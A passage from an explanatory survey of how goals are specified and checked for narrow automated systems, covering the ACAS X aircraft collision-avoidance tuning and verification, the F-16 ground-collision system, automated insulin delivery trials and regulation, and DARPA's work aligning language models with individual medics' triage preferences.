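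Lepird, a US Air Force officer studying at MIT, asked experts to compare finished designs instead. Each expert saw the simulated results of two designs and either chose one or called them equal. A program inferred from the answers how much weight to give each measure of performance, and a second program searched for costs that did well under those weights.

Lepird first turned each measure, such as the rate of near-collisions, into a score relative to a target:

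score = exp(−(measure / target)²)

The thesis prints this formula without the minus sign, which must be a mistake, since the printed version would give higher scores to designs with more near-collisions. With the minus sign, a design scores 0.37 if it exactly meets a target, 0.78 if its value is half the target, and 0.02 if its value is twice the target. A design's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

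Suppose design X scores 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for avoiding needless alerts, while Y scores 0.7 for both. If safety has a weight of 0.99 and alerts 0.01, X scores 0.894 overall and Y scores 0.700. An expert who prefers Y must therefore give safety a weight below two thirds, so that the 0.4 Y gains on alerts counts for more than the 0.2 it loses on safety.

Experts are not perfectly consistent, so Lepird did not treat any answer as final. The model assumes that an expert's weights vary a little from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution. If m is X's average lead over Y and s is the standard deviation of that lead, the probability of preferring X is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It does the same work as the Bradley-Terry formula. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and the spread of 0.1 that Lepird used, m/s is about 4.3, so an expert would almost never choose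 Y. One choice of Y is thus strong evidence against those weights. (The thesis divides by the variance where the derivation calls for the standard deviation. This changes how much inconsistency the model expects, though Lepird reports that the results are not very sensitive to that setting.)

A small test varied two of the system's parameters and measured only near-collisions and alerts. Lepird began with naively chosen weights of 0.990 on near-collisions and 0.010 on alerts. The weights inferred from an expert's comparisons of some of the first 50 designs were 0.508 and 0.492. These weights apply to scores, so meeting the target for alerts mattered to the expert about as much as meeting the target for near-collisions. This doesn't mean the expert thought one needless alert was as bad as one near-collision. The original weights had focused the search on safety, with too little emphasis on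 alerts.

In the full exercise, the team tuned the eight most important penalties and measured twelve aspects of safety and acceptability. They set the first weights by intuition and ran the search for several weeks. They then showed five of the best designs to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Europe's air traffic research programme SESAR, potential vendors and pilot associations. These groups stated which designs they preferred and commented that measures 1 and 2 were better than expected, that measures 3 and 4 should improve, if necessary at the expense of 1 and 2, and that measure 12 needed work.

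Lepird fed only the comparisons into the program, so the comments served as a check. The new weights were consistent with the comments. The table shows seven of the twelve measures, and lower values are better.

| Measure | Weight before | Weight after | Average result before | Average result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 2.567 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.566 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 2.227 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.228 × 10⁻⁶ |
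| 3 | 0.123 | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 11 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.232 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

Measures 3 and 4 improved by 6% and 8%, and measures 1 and 2 hardly changed. But the results did not closely follow the weights. The weight on measure 6 rose almost sevenfold and its result got slightly worse, while the weight on measure 11 was halved and its result improved by 90%.

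Lepird warns that the new weights may not explain the improvement, because the second search started where the first had stopped and should have produced better results anyway. A fair test would also have continued the first search with the old weights, but the team lacked the resources. Lepird repeated the procedure several times with similar success, but admits that this evidence is anecdotal.

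The comparisons could not determine all twelve new weights. Five designs form ten pairs, but their differences can fix at most four independent combinations of weights, so the rest had to come from the team's initial guesses. The program also treated everyone's answers as coming from a single expert whose opinions varied slightly. If pilots had wanted fewer alerts and regulators fewer near-collisions, it would have returned a compromise that neither group had chosen.

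Outsiders also can't judge the trade-off, because Lepird left the measures unnamed to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". The values of measures 1 and 2 are small enough to be near-collision rates. If they are, the experts were willing to accept slightly more collision risk in return for improvements elsewhere. That may well be reasonable, since pilots may ignore alarms they don't trust. But passengers also bear the risk, and they were consulted only through the regulators.

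For traffic alerts, Lepird used a program that mapped, without weights, the best available trade-offs between the number of alerts and the number of "surprise" advisories, which come with less than six seconds' warning. The map showed that if ACAS X had issued as many traffic alerts as TCAS, it would have had about three times as many surprises as TCAS.

The cause was the word "and" in the rule for traffic alerts. ACAS X issued an alert only if silence had a high cost *and* some advisory had a cost nearly as low. When two aircraft were at almost the same height, it was unclear which should climb, so every advisory had a high cost and the pilots got no alert. Better weights could not have fixed this, because the fault was in the rule. Lepird changed "and" to "or", redrew the map and let FAA experts choose a point on it. On the same test encounters, the new version gave 1,056 traffic alerts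 against 1,224 for TCAS, and both had 13 surprises.

### Simulated encounters

To test the system on realistic traffic, engineers built encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft behave when they come close. The main models were based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of each model samples the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another simulates their movement over time. Engineers then use Monte Carlo simulation to generate huge numbers of random encounters and count the near-collisions.

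Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to develop ACAS X.

| What the simulations measured | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, in 6 million encounters | 2.18 | 1.74 | −20% |
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, in 75 million encounters | 4.36 | 3.63 | −17% |
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, in 100,000 encounters named after the TCAS reversal fault | 411 | 187 | −54% |
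| Alerts, in 293,101 encounters | 252,656 | 121,267 | −52% |
| Reversals, in the same 293,101 encounters | 1,029 | 556 | −46% |

ACAS X therefore did better than TCAS on both safety and alerts. These figures are only as accurate as the encounter models, which describe traffic as it was when the radar recorded it. There may be too little data on new kinds of aircraft, in which case engineers have to rely on expert judgement.

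Random simulation also finds rare failures slowly. If a near-collision happens once in a billion encounters, engineers must simulate billions of encounters to estimate its rate. Adaptive stress testing uses an adversary program, like the searches for failures described earlier. The adversary controls random events, such as the pilots' turns and climbs before they receive advice. It earns a reward for causing a near-collision, loses points for a wide miss, and loses further points for improbable events. This steers it towards the most likely ways for the system to fail.

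Lee and colleagues ran the program on prototypes of ACAS X and found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. The starting positions were dangerous and the program searched for near-collisions, so these figures are not failure rates. In several cases the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so advice that had been right became wrong. In others a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice.

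The three-aircraft search exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate. They exchange "do not climb" and "do not descend" messages in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others avoid it. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were then given the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affected TCAS, and both teams were working on it.

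Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, the program kept 27,000 simulated paths for each comparison. In 28, aircraft nearly collided under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and in 39 the reverse happened. Some of the 28 show how alerting less often can lead to a near-collision. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both crews early enough, but ACAS X delayed its alert, and its advice to level off came too late.

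### Proofs and counterexamples

Unlike simulations, a mathematical proof can show that a failure never happens, if its assumptions hold. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out a "safe region" for each piece of advice, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it cannot have a near-collision. They used a theorem-proving program to check the argument, then compared the regions with the advice at 648.6 billion points in the ACAS X table.

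If pilots took three seconds to respond, the advice was either safe or impossible to improve at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, some 15 billion points, different advice would have been provably safer. Here is one of these counterexamples, with a pilot who responds at once:

- The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second.
- The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second.
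- They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they will meet in about 22 seconds.

With no advice, the pilot's aircraft would climb about 1,110 feet in that time and the intruder would descend by the same amount. They would cross altitudes while still far apart horizontally and end up more than 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb". Slowing the climb at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, takes the aircraft up another 50² / (2 × 8) ≈ 156 feet before it levels off. The intruder descends to 1,200 − 1,110 = 90 feet above the starting height. The two aircraft pass about 66 feet apart vertically, a near-collision caused by the advice. The developers traced this to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began improving them.

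The 2.3% is not a failure rate either, because the proof assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line, and a pilot who follows the first advice forever. The real system would often correct its advice a few seconds later. The comparison also leaves out the extra costs that ACAS X adds in flight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relax the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre. They still have to limit how sharply it manoeuvres, since no advice can save an aircraft from a more agile one that keeps turning towards it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how engineers can adapt one of the earlier proofs to a different form of the safe-region formula without starting again.

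Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The developers could give unsafe advice a prohibitive cost when computing the table, add such a cost in flight, or use a separate check to replace any unsafe advice before the pilot hears it. The separate check would make safety a hard rule, guaranteed whenever the proof's assumptions held.

Other researchers have tried to verify neural networks that imitate the tables. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, has about 5 gigabytes of tables, and a network can store roughly the same information in much less space, but nobody can read the advice off a network as they can off a table. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes researchers using automated solvers to check that a network's alerting regions were uniform and contained no inconsistent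 alerts. Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that researchers have verified about 50 properties of these networks. One is that the network gives no alert if the intruder is distant and much slower. Researchers can check only the properties they think of, and these properties concern single decisions, whereas a collision may result from several decisions in a row.

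### Flight tests, standards and service

During development, the ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of tests. For safety, they could use only a few geometries and had to keep the aircraft well apart. The flights still uncovered performance problems, and the team collected pilots' opinions of the alerts. They also used the data to correct their simulations.

In an operational evaluation that followed, aircraft carried ACAS X across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. The evaluation showed that the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft needed further changes, despite all the earlier simulation. There is no real substitute for having pilots fly with the alerts to find out whether they find them acceptable.

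RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, write the standards for these systems. Their committees, which include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, approve designs by consensus. The standard for the airliner version, DO-385A, contains the logic as computer code. Manufacturers therefore implement logic that the committee has already agreed on instead of interpreting a description in words, which makes verification simpler for them. Aviation authorities such as the FAA then approve the equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft.

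Regulators and researchers continue to monitor TCAS and ACAS X in service by collecting the reports that both systems broadcast by radio whenever they issue a resolution advisory. The TCAS reports showed where alerts conflicted with the normal layout of the airspace, which helped ACAS X's developers avoid many unwanted alerts. Few other autonomous systems automatically report every important decision to people outside the company that made them.

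No jet airliner anywhere had a mid-air collision in the nine years before January 2025, when a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended. The aircraft were only about 300 feet above the river, and TCAS does not issue resolution advisories that close to the ground. As at Warsaw, the equipment met its specification, but the specification did not provide what the people on board needed. ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for helicopters, is meant to extend protection to more of these encounters.

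### When the system takes the controls

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system acts without waiting for the pilot. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, and advice alone may be useless because pilots in hard turns can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash.

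Its developers ranked three requirements, from most to least important: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept pulling them away from the ground. The system therefore acts only at the last moment at which the manoeuvre will still work. A ranking also means the designers don't have to decide how many unwanted pull-ups are worth one avoided crash, as they would with ACAS X's costs. Some designers of driverless cars have ranked their rules for the same reason. The ranking cannot be completely strict, though, because any automatic manoeuvre carries some small risk of harm, so a system that put "do no harm" before everything else would never act.

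The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Singletary and colleagues have since tested a gentler system on a modified F-16. It blends the pilot's commands with automatic ones, giving the automatic commands more weight as the aircraft nears a limit, rather than switching abruptly to an automatic manoeuvre. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within every limit, including when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them.

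## Automated insulin delivery: a target set by doctors and adjusted by patients

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it for life. If they take too little, their glucose stays high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Too much insulin can lower their glucose so far that they quickly become confused or lose consciousness.

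An automated insulin delivery system handles part of a person's insulin dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a control algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. The sensor then measures the effect on glucose, and the loop repeats.

Insulin from a pump starts working slowly and keeps working for hours, so the algorithm has to dose for a glucose level that it can only predict. It can't take a dose back, so if it has given too much, it can only stop the pump while the patient eats something sugary. A few systems also carry glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Booijink, de Haan and colleagues (2026), in *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes*, enrolled 20 adolescents to test one. Because too much insulin can kill, limiting a pump to delivering insulin protects patients less than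 one might hope.

Insulin acts slowly, so most products are "hybrid" systems. The user enters meals and exercise, and the algorithm controls insulin delivery the rest of the time.

### The range the doctors chose

Researchers used to report glucose control in so many ways that their studies were hard to compare. In 2019 an international panel recommended how much of the day patients should spend in each range of glucose levels, measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The review *Time in range* lists the targets.

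| Patients | In range | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes | Over 70% of the day at 70–180 | Under 4% below 70, and under 1% below 54 | Under 25% above 180 |
| Frail patients | Over 50% at 70–180 | Under 1% below 70 | Under 10% above 250 |
| Pregnant women with type 1 diabetes | Over 70% at 63–140 | Under 4% below 63 | Under 25% above 140 |

In a 24-hour day, the first row allows six hours above the range but only 58 minutes below it, with no more than 14 of those minutes below 54. The panel therefore specified how much worse a low is than a high, which a range alone would not show. It also set different limits for different people. Frail patients should spend less than 15 minutes a day below 70, and in return the panel accepts much more time above 180.

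These targets are hard to reach without automation, and often hard to reach even with it. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* found that, after a year, 26% of children with glucose sensors spent more than 70% of the day in range.

### Weighing a low against a high

A daily percentage doesn't specify how much insulin to give at a particular moment, so many algorithms predict how glucose will change after each possible dose. They use a cost function to penalise predicted departures from a target, and choose the dose with the lowest penalty. They deliver only the first part of the planned insulin, then recalculate with the next reading. Engineers call this model predictive control.

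Designers can make a controller cautious about lows in several ways. The controller in *Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning* (2023) predicts glucose two hours ahead and aims for 110 mg/dL by day but 125 at night, to make dangerous night-time lows less likely. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control and System Identification for a Dual-hormone Artificial Pancreas* (2022) adds a penalty for glucose below 81 mg/dL, so the controller starts acting to avoid a low before glucose falls to the panel's threshold of 70. *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017) multiplies the penalty for any predicted glucose below the target by a weight, γ. The usual justification, which *Bayesian Optimization Assisted Meal Bolus Decision Based on Gaussian Processes Learning* (2021) gives, is that lows do immediate harm,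 while a temporary high does less harm.

Here is how γ affects one dose. Suppose a patient has just eaten and is equally likely to take the bus home or to walk. With no more insulin, their glucose in two hours would be 230 after the bus ride or 140 after the walk. Each unit of insulin lowers it by 50, and the target is 110. The cost is the square of the distance from the target, multiplied by γ if glucose ends up below it. For a dose of u units (between 0.6 and 2.4), the expected cost is

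½ × (120 − 50u)² + ½ × γ × (50u − 30)²

The first term covers the bus ride, which leaves glucose too high, and the second covers the walk, which leaves it too low. Their sum is lowest when 50u = (120 + 30γ) / (1 + γ).

| Weight on lows (γ) | Best dose | Glucose after the bus | Glucose after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 units | 155 | 65 |
| 2 | 1.2 units | 170 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.96 units | 182 | 92 |

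With equal weights, the patient ends the walk with low glucose. A weight of 2 keeps them in range after either the walk or the bus ride, and a weight of 4 leaves them slightly too high after the bus ride. *Data-Driven Robust Control* found a similar pattern in simulations of a scenario that tends to produce lows. Some minor lows occurred with a weight of 1 and none with 2 or 4, and the researchers chose 2 because glucose didn't run as high as with 4. If real patients sometimes have worse lows than the simulated ones, 4 might have been the better weight.

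The example also shows why hybrid systems take input from patients. If the patient had said they were going to walk, the best dose would have been 0.6 units, whatever the weight, and their glucose would have ended exactly on target.

### Who sets what

The panel's ranges describe a day of good glucose control, but the algorithm needs a specific glucose target, and the manufacturer decides which targets are available. The CamAPS FX app aims for 104 mg/dL by default and, according to *Closed-loop therapy*, lets users choose anything from 80 to 200. The manufacturer usually also decides how heavily the algorithm weighs low glucose. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fully closed-loop systems* that many commercial algorithms are trade secrets, so patients may have no way to find out the value of γ in their own pumps.

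Clinicians help patients choose a system and, for some products, enter settings such as the background rate of insulin. The twiist system relies on such settings. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that clinicians who raise twiist's limit on background insulin find that the system corrects high blood sugar quickly, even in people who rarely dose for meals.

Patients make the day-to-day adjustments. Exercise strengthens the effect of insulin, so an Omnipod 5 user can switch on a mode called Activity beforehand. According to the regulatory summary reproduced by Innolitics, this mode reduces insulin delivery and raises the target to 150. Patients don't always want the tightest control available. In the first human trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm, participants could set a target as low as 90, but Bellini writes that most stayed at 100 and a few chose a higher target.

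Some manufacturers now want to take over more of these decisions. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, told investors its planned "fully closed-loop" system would need no initial settings from clinicians and no mealtime action from patients. That should reduce the work for patients and doctors, but it also leaves them fewer ways to correct an unsuitable setting. Users of the CamAPS HX system don't announce meals either, but *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes two optional functions, "Boost" and "Ease Off", that temporarily make the dosing stronger or weaker.

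### Patients who built their own

Under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting, some people with diabetes and their relatives wrote their own control software years before anyone could buy an automated system, and ran it on off-the-shelf hardware. The best-known projects are OpenAPS, its Android version AndroidAPS, and Loop for the iPhone, and anyone can read their code.

The early versions required users to announce meals, as commercial systems did. Users then asked for help with the rise in glucose after meals, so developers added two features to OpenAPS. One delivers insulin earlier, as a series of very small doses, and the other responds to a rise that looks like an unannounced meal. Some users found that with the right settings they could stop announcing meals altogether. Others enter a rough estimate when they choose, and can change their approach from one meal to the next.

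In these projects, the people who write the specification also use the system themselves, which is rare among narrow systems. But the work is demanding. Lal and colleagues write that OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other system, that few specialists know how to tune them, and that help comes from online volunteers instead of a support line. Regulators have not cleared most of these systems, though Tidepool Loop, which grew out of the same community, has US clearance.

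The main test of an open-source system was a randomised trial called CREATE. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, the trial ran for 24 weeks at four sites in New Zealand and compared an open-source algorithm on a phone against a pump and sensor without such automation. Lal and colleagues call the results, published in 2022, "compelling evidence" that the system was safe and effective. They are not neutral, since one of them, Dana Lewis, belongs to OpenAPS and was an author of the trial. But other studies also found benefits. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop, and their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. That study had no control group, and people who set up their own system may be unusually committed to making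 it work.

### What the randomised trials found

One of the largest trials of a commercial system tested Tandem's Control-IQ on 168 people aged 14 and over for six months. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the system, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group, who had a pump and sensor without the full automation.

*Closed-loop systems* lists further trials, four of which appear below. A severe low is one in which the patient needs someone else's help. Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body has too little insulin. The last two columns give the number of events with the automated system and with the comparison treatment.

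| Participants | System | Design | Gain in time in range (percentage points) | Severe lows | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 children aged 2–6 | Control-IQ | Two groups, 13 weeks | 12.4 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 133 aged 6–18 | CamAPS FX or FlorenceM | Two groups, 6 months | 6.7 | 4, 3 | 2, 0 |
| 86 aged 6 and over | CamAPS FX | Two groups, 12 weeks | 10.8 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 37 aged 60 and over | CamAPS FX | Everyone tried both, 16 weeks each | 8.6 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

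The gains in time in range are large and consistent. For the youngest children, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports a 95% confidence interval of 9.5 to 15.3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

The trials are much weaker evidence on rare emergencies. Across the four trials, there were six severe lows with automation and six without. All four cases of ketoacidosis happened with automation, but four cases are too few to prove anything, especially as the automated group in the first trial was twice the size of the other. Still, Lal and colleagues mention concerns that automated systems carry a higher risk of ketoacidosis, and hope that pumps will one day use sensors for ketones, the acids involved. A patient could spend 75% of a month in range and still end up in hospital because the pump's tube came loose one night.

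Better control of high blood sugar doesn't always mean fewer lows. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials and found 11.75 percentage points more time in range, but no significant fall in daytime lows. The average user only just meets the panel's main target. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* pooled 37 trials and found that time in range averaged 70.8% in studies of adults and 64.1% in studies of children and teenagers.

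### Giving up meal announcements

Counting carbohydrates is tedious, and people often get it wrong or forget. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* identifies these mistakes as a cause of poor glucose control after meals. Several groups have therefore tested what happens when users stop announcing meals to the system.

*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest such trial, CLOSE IT, which used an open-source system. Adults announced their meals for 12 weeks, then 36 were randomly assigned to stop and 37 to continue for another 12. Time in range fell from 69% to 66% in those who stopped and from 70% to 69% in the others. The adjusted difference was 2.2 points, or about half an hour a day, in favour of announcing. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.2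 points to a gain of 1.7, so stopping could reduce time in range by as much as an hour and a half a day. Lal and colleagues add that the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, so its results may not apply to everyone.

The Vivera trial involved 24 adults, who spent three weeks with each of three approaches.

| Approach | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Announce every meal | 82.3% |
| Announce meals when they wanted to | 76.7% |
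| Announce no meals | 73.8% |

Time below 54 mg/dL was 0.2% to 0.3% in every phase. Announcing every meal gave the most time in range, but all three approaches met the panel's target. The 8.5-point difference between the first row and the last is about two hours a day. Some people would gladly accept two more hours outside the range if they never had to count carbohydrates again, and others would not. To decide, they also need to know how much of a burden each approach is, which the trial did not measure. The participants' diabetes was also already well controlled, and people who struggle more might get different results.

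Insulet has tested its system on 24 people with type 2 diabetes, most of whom still make some insulin. With the final algorithm and no mealtime doses, they spent an average of 68% of the time in range and had no severe lows. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet and Tandem each plan to apply for US clearance in 2027, and that the large trial needed for Vivera's approval has begun.

### Rules, standards and a drained battery

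The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these algorithms as "interoperable automated glycemic controllers". It created the category in 2019 for Control-IQ and published the requirements, called special controls, in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). A manufacturer has to:

- provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic situations
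- show in a study that those patients can use the device safely
- specify which sensors and pumps may connect to the controller
- show that treatment stays safe when a connection fails
- trace every hazard to a safeguard, and test that safeguard in the final design
- keep a record of commands, faults and alarms.

The controls contain no glucose target. They require clinical results to be "appropriate, as determined by FDA", which lets the agency judge each device on its merits, but the rule doesn't specify how many episodes of low blood glucose are too many. The default for children is stricter, because the label must warn against using the device in children unless there is evidence that it is safe for them.

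The main international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, also concerns how engineers should work, so a company could follow it fully and still aim for the wrong glucose level. It applies to any controller that adjusts a physiological variable, including those that use neural networks, and covers analysis, design, verification and validation (IEC, 2007). An amendment tightened the requirements on usability and validation (IEC, 2020).

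Developers usually test their algorithms on simulated patients first, so they can safely repeat situations such as a huge meal or an unplanned run. The results depend on whether the simulation includes what real people do. After a product goes on sale, the FDA can require more data collection to look for rare harms. Manufacturers must also agree on who will investigate when connected devices fail together.

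In 2024, those reports exposed a serious fault unrelated to dosing. On 12 February, Tandem released version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the repeated Bluetooth use drained the pump's battery. A pump with a flat battery delivers no insulin. MedTech Dive reports that Tandem received 224 injury reports in about two months. Medical Device Network reports that the recall covered 85,863 devices, with no deaths reported by mid-April. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

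Tandem released a corrected version of the app in March. Healio's *Tandem updates recall of mobile app causing rapid battery depletion* (2024) reports that in August the company had to warn users that the new version could drain the battery too. According to the FDA, Tandem released another version on 20 August, six months after the fault first appeared. Users noticed the problem quickly, as they should with a narrow system, but the first repair did not end it. No choice of target or γ would have prevented the problem, because the algorithm can't deliver the right dose through a pump that has switched off.

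### What a good score can hide

Doctors have agreed on a numerical target for blood glucose, and a sensor measures it all day, but the target keeps changing. In October 2026 a group led by Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D published a roadmap for insulin delivery systems that need no announcements from patients. Isaacs (2026) explains in *Diabetes Dialogue* that the roadmap lowers the upper limit from 180 mg/dL to 140 mg/dL because newer evidence links time in this tighter range more closely to whether small blood vessels are damaged. Systems in the lowest class must keep patients in the tighter range more than 50% of the time, roughly equivalent to the old target of 70% in the wider range. Those in the highest class must exceed 90%. All systems must keep time below 54 mg/dL under 1%.

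The roadmap also gives patients' own reports the same weight as glucose levels. A trial must show that patients improved if they were distressed by their diabetes or had a poor quality of life, and that those who were doing well got no worse. It must also enrol a representative group of patients. Otherwise a company could get an excellent score by recruiting only very dedicated people who eat few carbohydrates.

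Exercise shows why the glucose score was not enough. HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) reports that fear of lows keeps many people with type 1 diabetes from being active. Someone who gives up running may well spend more time in range. Lal and colleagues warn that systems without meal announcements may discourage exercise, because it becomes the one thing the user still has to announce. To reach the top class in the roadmap, a system must therefore get patients through 30 minutes of moderate exercise with no time below 54. The patients start this test in the tight range and have not eaten carbohydrates for two hours, so they have little insulin still at work, which makes the test easier than a walk straight after a large meal, as in the worked example.

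Alarms and prompts also add to the burden. Lal and colleagues mention systems that require extra calibrations when glucose stays high, or that leave automatic mode until the user intervenes. People who often miss mealtime doses could benefit most from automation, but they are also likely to get more of these interruptions. The FDA's special controls require the device to record its alarms but don't limit how many it may give.

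An average time in range also leaves out people who have no system. Lal and colleagues write that social and economic disadvantage can make it harder for patients to reach the targets, even in public health services. One study they cite found that ethnicity and socioeconomic status made no difference to adults' results with the Omnipod 5, which suggests that for some disadvantaged patients the main obstacle is getting a system. Official approval can make that easier. The FDA cleared twiist for adults with insulin-treated type 2 diabetes in October 2026, and Bellini expects the clearance to make insurers more willing to pay for the system.

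## Battlefield triage: matching decisions to experts who disagree

Committees of specialists agreed on one standard for blood glucose and one for mid-air collisions. DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, announced a programme for decisions on which specialists don't agree. Two experienced military leaders may choose differently in the same situation, and there is no right answer to judge them by. The programme, called In the Moment, therefore tries to align an algorithm with one trusted person instead of a shared standard. It began with battlefield triage and aims for software that could decide without a human approving each choice.

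### Why trained medics disagree

Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. A common scheme sorts them into four groups: immediate, delayed, minimal (minor injuries) and expectant (unlikely to survive).

The scheme leaves hard choices open. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, give the example of the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, when one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. They write that experts differ in how they read such situations, what they choose and when they act.

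Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether a patient would survive surgery. Others would remain even if the medics agreed on every fact. One medic may treat the most badly wounded soldier, and another may use the same time and supplies on several soldiers who are more likely to live.

### From a medic to a profile

The programme's researchers first choose attributes, tendencies that might explain why medics decide differently from one another. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, took six attributes from psychology and interviews with triage experts.

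| Attribute | What a person who scores high tends to do |
|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when an exception might help |
| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group, status or past actions |
| Risk aversion | Accept a slightly worse average result to avoid uncertainty |
| Continuing care | Stay with the present patient instead of switching to a new one |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who behaved well, such as someone hurt while helping others |
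| Utilitarianism | Save the most people, even by withholding care from those unlikely to benefit |

The list of attributes has changed several times. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) started with three attributes that they defined with a retired military surgeon, and later concentrated on two: how much a medic cares about the number of lives saved and about the survivors' quality of life. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, used four: the patient's moral responsibility for the situation, whether the patient belongs to the medic's own unit, the medic's personal safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones. The researchers therefore decide which differences between medics can count, since the medic supplies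 only the values for the attributes they chose.

The researchers then measure the attributes with short scenarios, called probes, that each present a hard choice. People are not perfectly consistent, so Cohn and colleagues record each attribute as a probability distribution instead of a single number. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but they used far fewer and smoothed the results statistically.

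### Setting an algorithm to a profile

Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios and gave them to language models, with a prompt describing a high or low level of one attribute. They also tried a voting method, in which they asked the model five times with the prompt for the level they wanted and five times with the prompt for the opposite level, then counted each answer in the second set as a vote against that choice. The table shows how often each model made the choice labelled high when prompted for high, and the choice labelled low when prompted for low. Guessing would give about 50%.

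| Model | No attribute given (high, low) | Prompt only (high, low) | Prompt and voting (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B | 49.4%, 50.6% | 79.6%, 76.1% | 83.0%, 86.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | 54.5%, 45.5% | 73.0%, 64.2% | 80.5%, 84.9% |
| Falcon, 7B | 60.6%, 39.4% | 58.3%, 38.6% | 46.5%, 48.9% |

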